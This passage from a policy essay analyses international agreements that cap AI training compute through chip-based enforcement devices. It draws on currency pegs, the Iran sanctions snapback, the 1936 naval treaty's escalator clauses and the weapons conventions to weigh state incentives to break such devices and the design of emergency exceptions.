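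The countries that left gained partly at the expense of those that stayed. Eichengreen and Sachs found that devaluing countries attracted gold from abroad, which put further pressure on countries still bound by the old price. They argue that all countries could have recovered sooner if they had devalued together and expanded their money supplies.

### Argentina, Hong Kong and Switzerland

Argentina's consumer prices rose more than twentyfold in 1990. In March 1991 its Congress passed a law that tied the currency to the US dollar from 1 April, and from 1992 one peso was worth one dollar. Inflation fell to about 4 percent by 1994. Two unexpected changes then made Argentine goods too expensive. The dollar strengthened and pulled the peso up with it, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentina's output shrank every year from 1999 to 2002.

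The peg's credibility had made it harder to abandon. Because they trusted the exchange rate, households and companies had borrowed in dollars, and a devaluation would have ruined many of them. The government therefore kept the peg, and depositors eventually began emptying their bank accounts. In December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals, and the president resigned after deadly riots. Argentina then defaulted on its debt and gave up the peg in January 2002. By the middle of the year a dollar cost more than three and a half pesos. Output fell by about 11 percent in 2002, then grew by almost 9 percent in 2003.

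Hong Kong has kept its currency close to 7.80 per US dollar since October 1983, but the peg has caused economic hardship. During the Asian financial crisis, overnight interest rates briefly reached 280 percent in October 1997, and output fell by about 6 percent in 1998. Consumer prices then declined for more than five years, because wages and prices had to adjust in place of the exchange rate. Large reserves and little public debt helped the government keep the peg. It also used considerable discretion to defend its rule. In August 1998 it spent about $15 billion on shares to defeat speculators who were betting against both the currency and the stock market.

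Switzerland's commitment was legally much weaker. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let a euro cost less than 1.20 francs, because a strong franc was hurting exporters. It could not run out of money to defend this limit, because it could create as many francs as it needed to buy euros. By the end of 2014 it held foreign currency worth about three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output, and the euro was weakening. On 15 January 2015 it abandoned the limit without warning, days after a senior official had publicly defended it. The franc rose by about 30 percent within minutes and ended the day nearly 20 percent higher.

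The bank could hardly have given notice, because investors would have bought francs at the old price until the announced end date. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually require a state to tell the others months before leaving.

### Bulgaria

Bulgaria's currency board is one of the clearest successes. In late 1996 the country had a banking crisis and its government was losing public support. Consumer prices rose by 243 percent in February 1997 alone. According to the IMF (1999), earlier attempts to control inflation had failed, and people were coming to believe that only a visible system based on rules would be credible. The board began operating on 1 July 1997 and tied the lev to the German mark, and later to the euro. The IMF's *From Hyperinflation to the Euro* reports that inflation was down to 22 percent by 1998 and that the economy grew by 3.5 percent that year, after two years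 of steep decline.

The currency board lasted until Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, at 1.95583 levs per euro. *Bulgaria adopts the euro* (Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh, 2025) reports that the government ran budget surpluses in 13 of the past 27 years. Public debt was 23.8 percent of GDP in 2024, the second-lowest in the European Union. Because the government could not print money, it had to borrow cautiously to keep the board credible. Falagiarda and colleagues expect that spending pressures may grow now that this constraint is gone.

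Bulgaria also had favourable conditions. In the 15 years before it adopted the euro, its booms and recessions closely followed those of the euro area, so interest rates that suited its neighbours mostly suited Bulgaria. In the model's terms, the surprises that called for a separate Bulgarian policy were small. The peg itself may have helped align the two economies, so it is hard to tell how much was luck. Bulgaria also avoided the problem that ended the Swiss limit. It left its rule by adopting an even stricter one, and investors had no reason to expect a sudden change in the exchange rate.

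### Where an AI limit differs from a peg

The model's condition is hard to apply to AI because both sides of it may be large. The temptation is clearly strong if winning a race would bring lasting power. Surprises are also likely when estimates of the yearly gain from better training methods run from twofold to fiftyfold. Nobody has measured either quantity in a common unit, so governments can use the inequality to identify what to argue about, but not to decide whether to adopt a rigid cap.

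Governments usually adopt currency pegs on their own and mostly need to convince their own citizens and investors. In an AI agreement, each rival accepts limits in exchange for the others doing the same, so if one escapes, the others lose the protection they joined to get. The gold standard is the closest currency case, because each country that left made life harder for those that stayed. It is good evidence for letting all parties loosen a limit together, but much weaker evidence for letting one party loosen it alone, since the early leavers' gains were partly their neighbours' losses.

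Breaches of an AI agreement may also be harder to see than breaches of a currency peg. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, and people knew within minutes that the Swiss limit had gone. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules so that people would notice when a policymaker deviated. A secret training run might go unnoticed for months. Reputation can't restrain a government whose breach nobody sees, so the case for mechanical enforcement is stronger for AI than for money.

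A government can also restore a currency rule after breaking it. Argentina's economy was growing again within about a year, and Bulgaria turned a worthless currency into a trusted one. But a new AI agreement could not recall copies of a dangerous model. The loss formula leaves out such permanent harm because it treats each period as a fresh start. If a breach could do permanent damage, the strict rule would be worth keeping at a higher level of surprise than the formula suggests.

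This argument only supports making rules hard to loosen. In the currency model, the government is always tempted towards inflation, and discretion does harm because people expect the government to give in. Under a compute limit, a government is tempted to allow its own developers more computation. Letting officials tighten the limit quickly in an emergency therefore undermines the commitment much less than letting them loosen it, although a state might still use that power to hold back a rival. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested that, except in emergencies, changes to economic rules should be slow, perhaps taking effect only after two years.

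The history of currency pegs also offers little evidence about rules that a government physically cannot leave. Argentina ended its peg with a new law and Switzerland with an announcement, whereas a state bound by a ruleset would need other states' signatures to leave. Euro membership is a closer comparison, because a member has no currency of its own to devalue and would have to create one. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008, and in 2015 its government came close to leaving. It closed the banks for three weeks, accepted its creditors' terms and stayed. But Greece depended on loans from the other members, and a major power with its own chip industry would be in a much stronger position to refuse.

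## When would a state break the device rather than comply?

Greece stayed in the euro because its government expected leaving to be worse than its creditors' terms. Argentina gave up its peg once keeping it had become the worse choice. A government whose chips enforce an AI agreement would make the same kind of comparison. Let $B$ be the cost of staying bound and $K$ the cost of breaking out, including the engineers' work and any chips they ruin. Let $F$ be the harm that other states would do in return, and $q$ the probability that they notice and respond. The state complies as long as

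$$B < K + qF .$$

A device that is hard to defeat raises $K$, but the state can still choose to break it because the chips sit in the state's own data centres. A capable government could probably defeat the device with enough time, or switch to chips that lack it. No state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could keep production spread out so that none acquires one.

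The device may also raise $B$, because chips that don't follow their own government's orders reduce the state's sovereignty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that a state becomes more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, although the agreement Finke considers has no such devices and relies mainly on reputation for compliance.

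### The same state in peace and in a war scare

The figures here are invented. Over the next ten months, staying bound will cost a state \$20 billion in lost business and research. Breaking out would cost \$30 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that other states would respond with measures costing it another \$100 billion. The expected cost of breaking out is $30 + 0.4 \times 100 = 70$ billion dollars, which is more than the cost of staying bound, so the state complies.

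Then a neighbour masses troops on the border. The state's generals believe that a stronger AI system, which the ruleset forbids them to train, could decide the war. The government now puts the cost of staying bound at \$200 billion, and the state breaks out even though nothing else has changed. Doubling $K$ would raise the expected cost of breaking out to only \$100 billion. To deter the state with penalties alone, the others would have to threaten more than \$425 billion of harm at the same odds.

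The device can still change the state's decision if defeating it is slow. Suppose the \$200 billion builds up at \$20 billion a month and the engineers need seven months to free the chips. Breaking out would then spare the state only the last three months, worth \$60 billion. That is less than the \$70 billion it would expect to lose, so it complies with the limit.

A government that foresees this can do the seven months' work in peacetime. Having a secret method ready would leave it \$130 billion better off in a war. If it sees a 5 percent chance of such a war each year, the method is worth up to \$6.5 billion a year, even if the government never uses it. So a device that is slow to defeat gives states a reason to start early. A rival that discovers the work can't easily tell whether the government is taking a precaution or preparing a breach. A lawful way to leave would weaken the incentive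 to start early.

### War

War gives a state more to lose by staying bound and also weakens the penalty for breaking the device, because an enemy that has already cut off trade has little left to threaten. If the enemy is an approver, it can also refuse to sign the next ruleset. If each update lasts three months and the old rules can't be extended, the other side's chips would lock down within three months. A state that expects war therefore has a reason to free its chips before the fighting starts, especially if it could face a lockdown. The device mainly deters a state that expects a short war or can't spare the chips it might lose in the attempt.

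Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding operating licences. They don't expect either bloc to do this regularly, but the ability would give the weaker bloc a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. That might work in peacetime, but at the start of a war, shutting off the enemy's chips would be an obvious first move, and both sides would want to be ready for it. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to stop an army from replacing the AI chips in its weapons with unrestricted ones when war begins.

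A baseline ruleset would reduce the pressure, because a country at war could go on using the approved AI systems it already had.

### A suspected breach

Suppose intelligence reports suggest that a rival has already freed its chips. If the reports are true, staying bound will cost the state \$300 billion, and if they are false, it will cost the usual \$20 billion. Let $s$ be the probability that they are true. With the other figures unchanged, the state breaks out when

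$$300s + 20(1-s) > 70 ,$$

which means when $s$ is above about 0.18. A suspicion of less than one in five is enough. The rival may be innocent, but it will notice the preparations and do the same calculation.

Chips that can prove which ruleset they are running would help to ease a state's suspicion that the other side has compromised the devices. But a state that had compromised them might also be able to falsify the proof, so the proof is least reliable when the suspicion is correct.

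Waiting is more dangerous if the device fails for only one state, because that state can refuse to sign relief and let the others' chips lock down. Aarne and Petrie fear that the others might then take "drastic, destabilizing actions" to stop the escaped state from becoming dominant. A government that sees this risk has little reason to wait for proof, so here too the threat of a lockdown encourages states to break out early.

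The agreement could let the other approvers grant relief without the suspected violator's signature. That would remove much of the pressure to break the device, but it would also let those approvers free their own chips by accusing an innocent state.

### An outsider catches up

A lockdown can't deter a country outside the agreement, whose chips lack the device. Finke imagines a country that was far behind but has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

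A three-month ruleset would come up for renewal at least once during construction. Because the outsider threatens all the parties, they could then sign a higher limit together, so this crisis gives them the least reason of the three to break out early. The main exception is if an approver friendly with the outsider withholds its signature.

The problem would return as training methods improved. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computation at which a control stops working. If dangerous training came to need less computation than that, outsiders could keep appearing faster than the parties could find them. The disadvantage of staying bound would then increase permanently, and raising the limit would not help for long.

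### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The closest real case is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran, which governments designed so that no single power could stop it. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. If Iran cheated, new sanctions would need a Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Just Security explains that the negotiating powers wanted a way around this veto.

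The Iran nuclear deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions by having the Security Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) includes the text of the resolution that set out this procedure. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote. If no member proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. Unless that resolution passed, which a veto could prevent, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

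The state that had given notice could call off the process if the dispute was settled in time. Iran had said ten years in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments, and the resolution records that statement.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the nuclear limits. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback anyway. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving, and they disregarded the attempt. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer verify Iran's uranium stockpile.

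Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, so its supporters had to use it before then or lose it. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'*). They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The three governments said that Iran "did not engage seriously" with the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

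On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later, a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the 2015 resolution by six months failed. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

The mechanism worked as designed, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. A Russian diplomat told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no ...", according to RFE/RL (2025). CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the objection that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's own 35-day dispute procedure. Iran moved to suspend a recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. In December its ambassador argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and had no further legal effect, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided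 over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

UN staff treated the sanctions as in force and restored the official sanctions list. But the committee that oversees the sanctions needed a chair, whom the Council's members must agree on. The dispute left all the Council's committees without agreed leaders for eight months, the longest such delay in the Council's history (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

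A panel of experts was supposed to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. The war in Iran had by then lasted more than six months, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Inspectors still could not verify the status of a stockpile that the IAEA had put at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. After the vote, American diplomats said they would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on finding a chair for the committee, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

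### A rule that fires and a rule that states obey

Snapback's designers removed the veto from the trigger but left it in the steps that followed. The sanctions could return without a vote, but the expert panel needed one to continue, and the committee needed Russia's agreement to appoint a chair. Banks, ports and customs offices also had to apply the sanctions, and two of Iran's most important partners denied that they were in force. Western governments still treat them as binding. One option is for France, Germany, Britain and the United States to monitor the sanctions outside the UN, as was done for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the expert panel there in 2024.

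A chip that locks down stops the computation whether or not its owner accepts the legal argument, which is an advantage over the Security Council.

But the lockdown can also give the state a reason to break the device, even if the state never meant to cheat and even if the lockdown was a mistake. In the invented peacetime case, staying bound cost the state \$20 billion, and it expected to lose \$70 billion by breaking out. If a lockdown also stopped its AI services, staying locked might cost \$150 billion, more than breaking out. If the other parties had already imposed their penalties, the threat of them would no longer deter the state.

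Iran may have reasoned similarly, since the return of sanctions left it with less to lose by ending its cooperation with inspectors. But the bombing in June had already done much of the damage to inspections, and one case can't show how much the sanctions added.

### Delay and visibility are still worth having

A device can be useful even if a state could eventually break it. If breaking it takes months, a government can't abandon the agreement on impulse during a crisis that may be over in weeks. Inspectors and intelligence agencies also have more time to notice the attempt.

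Gan's model helps show how much this time could matter. In Gan's main example, a pause can last only while the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond to a secret breakout. After two years it has only 5.74, so the pause would end. Gan doesn't include enforcement devices, but suppose the follower first had to spend two months defeating them. If the leader noticed at once, it would have 7.74 months, and the pause could continue. If the leader noticed only when the follower's chips were free, it would still have 5.74 months, or just 3.74 if it then needed two months to free its own chips.

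Better monitoring would help even without a device. In the same example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which a pause can hold from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

These figures favour devices that reveal tampering early, and responses that don't depend on chips under the same restrictions.

### Trade throttling

Trade restrictions are one such response. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes "trade throttling", meaning restrictions that a government can tighten or relax. It argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten such restrictions to bring about a deal that limits both countries.

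If the same restrictions also enforced the deal, they would raise $F$, the penalty, instead of $K$. A state that had escaped could veto changes to a ruleset but not another country's tariffs. A government could also match the restriction to the breach and lift it if the accusation turned out to be wrong, but it couldn't restore a chip that a tamper sensor had destroyed.

Smaller penalties may deter better, because governments are more willing to impose them. In the invented example, a \$100 billion penalty with a 40 percent chance of being imposed had an expected cost of \$40 billion. A \$50 billion penalty with a 90 percent chance would have an expected cost of \$45 billion.

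Trade throttling brings back the discretion that automatic enforcement was meant to remove. Officials have to decide that a breach has occurred and accept losses to their own exporters, and they may prefer to overlook the breach. The target can retaliate with trade restrictions or, as Iran's case suggests, turn to partners that refuse to take part in the throttling. A deal that binds both countries also needs a way to punish the United States, so China would have to be able to throttle trade too.

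The threat is weakest in a war scare. If a response is 90 percent likely, the penalty would have to exceed about \$189 billion to keep the state in the earlier example from breaking out. A government that expects an invasion may already assume it will lose much of that trade.

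## Should there be exceptions for emergencies and self-defence?

In the hypothetical war scare, the state broke the device because it had no lawful way to train the model its generals wanted. An escape clause would let the state train the model lawfully and stay in the agreement, but either the chip would have to detect the emergency or someone would have to send it a signal.

### What a chip can recognise

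Governments might want an exception to keep hospitals and power grids running, to respond to a cyberattack or a pandemic, to defend against an armed attack, or to keep up with a country outside the agreement that has passed the limit.

Essential services are the easiest case because nobody would have to declare an emergency. A baseline ruleset would let a chip run any model that authorities had signed as safe, whether it was working for a hospital or a bank. A chip can't verify that difference, and Petrie and colleagues list the real beneficiary of a computation among the things their devices could not verify. Authorities could also sign common programs that have nothing to do with AI, such as a grid operator's simulations.

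Pandemics are harder, because designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen can involve much the same data. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might block training on dangerous biological data everywhere except in controlled facilities. In an outbreak, that rule would also stop an ordinary laboratory from working on a vaccine. A chip could lift the rule when it received a signed emergency declaration from the World Health Organization, but officials would then be making the decision. The organisation's polio emergency, declared in May 2014, was still in force eleven years later, so an exception tied to such a declaration would need its own end date. No comparable body exists for cyberattacks, and a victim may have only hours to respond.

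Chips are worst at detecting an armed attack. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They speculate that a drone run by a language model might distinguish attack from defence and refuse to attack. But they don't know which strikes on an enemy's weapons inside enemy territory should count as defensive. Governments disagree about this too, and both sides in a war often claim self-defence.

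A chip also has no information about a data centre in a country outside the agreement. But the parties may be able to establish the facts through satellites and informants, and they all have a similar interest in doing so.

Exceptions other than those for essential services need either a human decision or a quota small enough to be tolerable however the state uses it.

A small quota may be enough for many kinds of defence. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that adversaries can build AI weapons from task-specific systems, using specialised data and widely available hardware. If attackers don't need a frontier model, defenders often won't either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone use up to $10^{22}$ FLOP without approval to train a model or adapt an existing one. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to do that much training,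 so 1,600 chips would take less than two hours.

### Five designs and how states could abuse them

A baseline ruleset would provide a guaranteed minimum, but a state could abuse it by approving a dangerous model of its own as an essential service. Petrie and colleagues warn that states could undermine an international ruleset if each could grant itself such permissions. The parties would therefore have to approve models together, and do so in peacetime.

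The parties could keep a data centre in reserve, with chips that do nothing until several keyholders have signed a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe licences for a single training run, so the keyholders could approve one vaccine model without opening the reserve to other work. Suppose five states hold keys, two of them rivals and three neutral, and any three can open the reserve. The neutral states could then help either rival without the other's consent. They could also open the reserve for a friendly state that faced no emergency, or refuse a request because they feared reprisals.

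One option is to give each state a yearly quota for exceeding the cap without permission, provided it tells the others immediately. A state could abuse this by treating the quota as a normal allowance, or by using one year's quota in December and the next year's in January. Applying the limit to any twelve-month period would prevent states from combining two quotas this way. Reporting is harder to enforce because the chip's owner controls what leaves the chip and could suppress the report. The chip could be designed to stay under the cap until it received a signed receipt from an outside registry, but then the registry could block the exception by withholding the receipt. Accepting a receipt from any one of several registries would make that less likely.

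**A joint override** would let the approvers raise the cap by all signing a higher one prepared in advance. This suits a threat from outside, which affects them all, but any approver can demand something in return for its signature. It would not help a state under attack by another approver, because the attacker could refuse to sign.

An exception could let a state exceed the cap if it gave something up in return, such as twice as much computation the following year. But a rich or desperate state might accept that loss.

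In each design that permits new training, the model would still exist after the emergency. Petrie and colleagues' idea of controlled deployment could limit its later use. The model would leave the chips that trained it only in encrypted form, and only specified chips could decrypt and run it. If those chips also needed a licence that expired when the emergency ended, the state could no longer use the model. The protection would fail if someone defeated the devices, and the researchers would still remember what they had learned.

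### Why using an exception should cost something

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two countries agree to keep trade barriers low, but either government may come under sudden pressure from its own industries. An escape clause lets that government raise its barriers for a while, accept a penalty that both sides set in advance, and then return to the agreement. Without the clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse.

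Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements with such clauses last longer and are easier to reach, because governments know that one bad year will not trap them. The price of using the clause has to be high enough that governments don't use it constantly and lose the benefits of cooperation, but low enough that they don't ignore it and break the agreement. Governments pay voluntarily because they want to remain parties, and the international institution only has to confirm the payment.

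Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found some support for this theory in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). They found that countries with effective anti-dumping laws, which let a government raise tariffs on unfairly cheap imports, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs.

This example uses invented figures to show how states might set the price for exceeding a compute limit. It keeps the earlier example's expected cost of \$70 billion for breaking out. Exceeding the limit would be worth \$20 billion to a state in 80 percent of years, \$45 billion in the 15 percent with moderate trouble, and \$200 billion in the 5 percent with a grave emergency. Each time a state lawfully exceeds the limit, it does \$50 billion of harm to the other parties. Breaking the device does \$300 billion of harm, because it wrecks the agreement.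 The state pays the fee to the other parties, so it does not change the total across all parties.

| Fee (\$ billion) | What the state does | Average yearly gain before the fee | Average yearly harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Breaks the device in grave emergencies | 6.5 | 15 | −8.5 |
| 10 | Uses the exception every year | 32.75 | 50 | −17.25 |
| 30 | Uses it in moderate trouble and grave emergencies | 16.75 | 10 | 6.75 |
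| 60 | Uses it only in grave emergencies | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | Breaks the device in grave emergencies | 6.5 | 15 | −8.5 |

A \$10 billion fee for using the exception is worse than having no exception. The best fee is between the \$50 billion harm to the others and the \$70 billion cost of breaking out. The state then uses the exception only when it gains more than the others lose, and it never has a reason to break the device instead.

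In a war, the best fee may be lower. If penalties no longer deter the state, breaking out might cost it only \$30 billion, so it would break out rather than pay a \$60 billion fee. It would still pay a fee of \$25 billion, which in peacetime would give the same total as a \$30 billion fee, only slightly below the best result. Alternatively, each state could deposit \$40 billion with a neutral country and forfeit it for breaking the device, which would bring the cost of breaking out back to \$70 billion even in wartime.

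No fee deters a state that expects to win the race with a single training run under the exception. Governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model pay because they value future cooperation, and a state about to become dominant may not. The parties would therefore have to limit the size of the exception as well as charge for it.

### The escalator clauses of 1936

The best precedent for a numerical limit with built-in exceptions is the Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the chief American negotiator regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed. The signatories could not safely accept fixed limits while Japan remained free to exceed them, so they included several provisions for relaxing the limits, which became known as escalator clauses.

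One clause of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* was automatic. The treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without another vote. A machine could have applied this clause, because it depended only on a date and a list of signatures. But Britain had already begun building battleships with 14-inch guns and kept that calibre, while the United States switched to 16-inch guns for its new ships.

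Other clauses relied on each government's judgement. A party that believed another country's cruisers threatened its security could build larger cruisers after giving notice and reasons. Every other party then gained the same right. A party at war could suspend any obligation that materially affected its defence, but it had to name the obligation, and the others could then suspend theirs too. A separate clause let parties change their building programmes if circumstances changed. According to the text in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of historical newspapers and documents, ships that another party had built within the limits did not count as a change.

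Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty exceeded the limits, a party could exceed them too, as far as it thought its security required. That party had to say how far it meant to go and why, and the parties then had three months to agree on keeping the increase small.

By early 1938 Japan was refusing to say what battleships it was building. On 8 March the State Department (1938) told its embassy in London that it wanted no upper limit on the size of battleships or their guns. In the same telegram, it called using Article 25 "open to serious objection" because the evidence was not completely convincing. The United States nevertheless gave formal notice around 1 April, as Papers Past's *Naval Force* reported. After three months of talks, the three governments raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches, according to Hansard (1938), the record of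 the British Parliament.

The consultation had turned an American request for no limit into a limit about 29 percent higher than the old one. But the increase soon spread to other countries. Germany also signed a protocol, according to Papers Past's *Britain, France, U.S.A*. The Soviet Union accepted the same limit in early July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938), and Italy joined in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

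The Americans' suspicion was correct. *Navy Strength*, an April 1938 news report in Papers Past, reported a warning from Japanese naval circles that Japan would have to build bigger ships if other countries exceeded 35,000 tons. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons, five months earlier. The clause let the parties respond without abandoning the treaty, but the new limit was still far below what Japan was building. An AI agreement that required proof before raising its cap might bind the parties for too long, while one that accepted suspicion would allow an increase even if the suspicion was false.

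### Who judges a security exception?

The world's main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. If the country alone decides what this exception covers, the exception has no limit.

A WTO panel addressed this in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security decision, and the United States took a similar view. The panel disagreed and held that a panel may decide whether a war or emergency exists. The country may then judge what measures are necessary, but it must act in good faith, and the measures must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won under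 this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

An AI agreement could divide the decision in the same way. Other parties or a neutral body would confirm that an attack or an outbreak had happened, and the victim would choose how to respond within its quota. That would prevent the most blatant abuse, but only if governments accepted the ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels found that no such emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that no longer had any judges, which left the cases unresolved.

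### Defensive research on forbidden weapons

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban the weapons but allow research into protection against them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limit on these quantities and provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation. Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission of a violation.

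A weapons programme can look like a violation even when the government running it publicly defends it. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it would spread its contents. American officials called the work defensive, but critics replied that the United States would hardly have accepted that explanation from another country.

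The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a quota instead. Each country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined. That is enough to test gas masks and antidotes but far too little for a large war. Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Each country must also declare the facilities that make these chemicals and admit inspectors, who can check whether it exceeds the limit without having to judge its intentions.

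This is the closest model for a defensive compute quota, though the quota would give weaker protection because a state can copy a model and run it indefinitely, whereas an army uses up a chemical by firing it. A quota that is a small share of a country's total computing power could also be large enough to train one dangerous model, so the parties would have to compare it with the cap on a single training run.

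### Self-defence and necessity

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves every state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state may act without permission but must report immediately to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the necessary measures. This resembles the quota with immediate reporting. Failure to report has some legal weight. In 1986 the International Court of Justice counted it against the United States, which claimed to have been defending Nicaragua's neighbours.

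Self-defence doesn't excuse every breach of a treaty. States wrote some obligations specifically for wartime, and both weapons conventions ban the weapons they cover under any circumstances. If an AI agreement did not mention war, the parties could dispute whether the limit was meant to apply during one.

A state might also plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the conditions in 2001. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea. (A separate doctrine, on changed circumstances, concerns leaving a treaty.)

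Courts have applied these conditions strictly but not always consistently. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, foreign investors sued it for breaking its promises to them. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), a tribunal rejected the plea of necessity, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. A year later, in *LG&E v. Argentina*, another tribunal accepted the plea for about 17 months of the same crisis.

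Both cases took years to decide, and Argentina had already acted. A state bound by a chip cannot act first and plead necessity afterwards unless it breaks the device. The parties would have to decide in advance which emergencies the chip should allow for, even though the plea is meant to cover emergencies that nobody planned for.

### What the AI drafts provide

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no exception that lets a party exceed the training caps in self-defence. The nearest provision lets the technical body authorise safe activities, though either the United States or China could veto this. The draft also allows emergency transfers of chips, with notice as soon as practicable, and lighter physical inspections at sites sensitive for national security, but neither provision raises the caps.

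*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for special authorisations, so no single country could block one. It would also treat 30 days of silence from the agency as approval of a medium-sized training run, unless the agency had asked for more time. The later version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. This makes cheating harder but also lets either government delay the other's work in an emergency.

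Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 to justify stopping AI development by force. Their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, other parties could then sabotage or bomb the data centre, and all parties would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation if it was measured. A country that trained a forbidden model to defend itself against an invasion could therefore be lawfully attacked under the treaty. This follows from Scher and colleagues' belief that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. That reasoning is less convincing for a model only slightly above the cap, which they set low as a precaution.

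Finke's recommended terms include a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances but no temporary exemption.

### Would a defensive exception swallow the rule?

Rivals can't be sure that a country will use a new model only for defence, so if it invokes a defensive exception, they have a reason to invoke theirs. The naval limit rose this way for six countries within about six months. Finke also warns that companies with a stake in AI would try hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. Under an emergency exception, they would have a reason to exaggerate cyberattacks.

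Supporters of an exception reply that states won't sign or keep an agreement that leaves them defenceless. Rosendorff and Milner's theory supports them, and so does the naval treaty, which would have been hard to accept without its escalator clauses. The weapons conventions are evidence against this, because each has about 190 parties even though neither lets a country use the forbidden weapons to save itself. States had been less willing to accept such a limit earlier, and many that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which also banned the use of such weapons, reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

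States could accept an absolute ban because they had other means of defence, such as gas masks, vaccines, conventional forces and, for some, nuclear weapons. They could accept a compute limit for a similar reason if they could defend themselves with the AI they already had. Letting countries run approved models freely and make small-scale adaptations would largely give them that ability without allowing anyone to train a new frontier model. In a pandemic, or if a threat arose from outside the agreement, the parties could jointly open a compute reserve or raise the limit.

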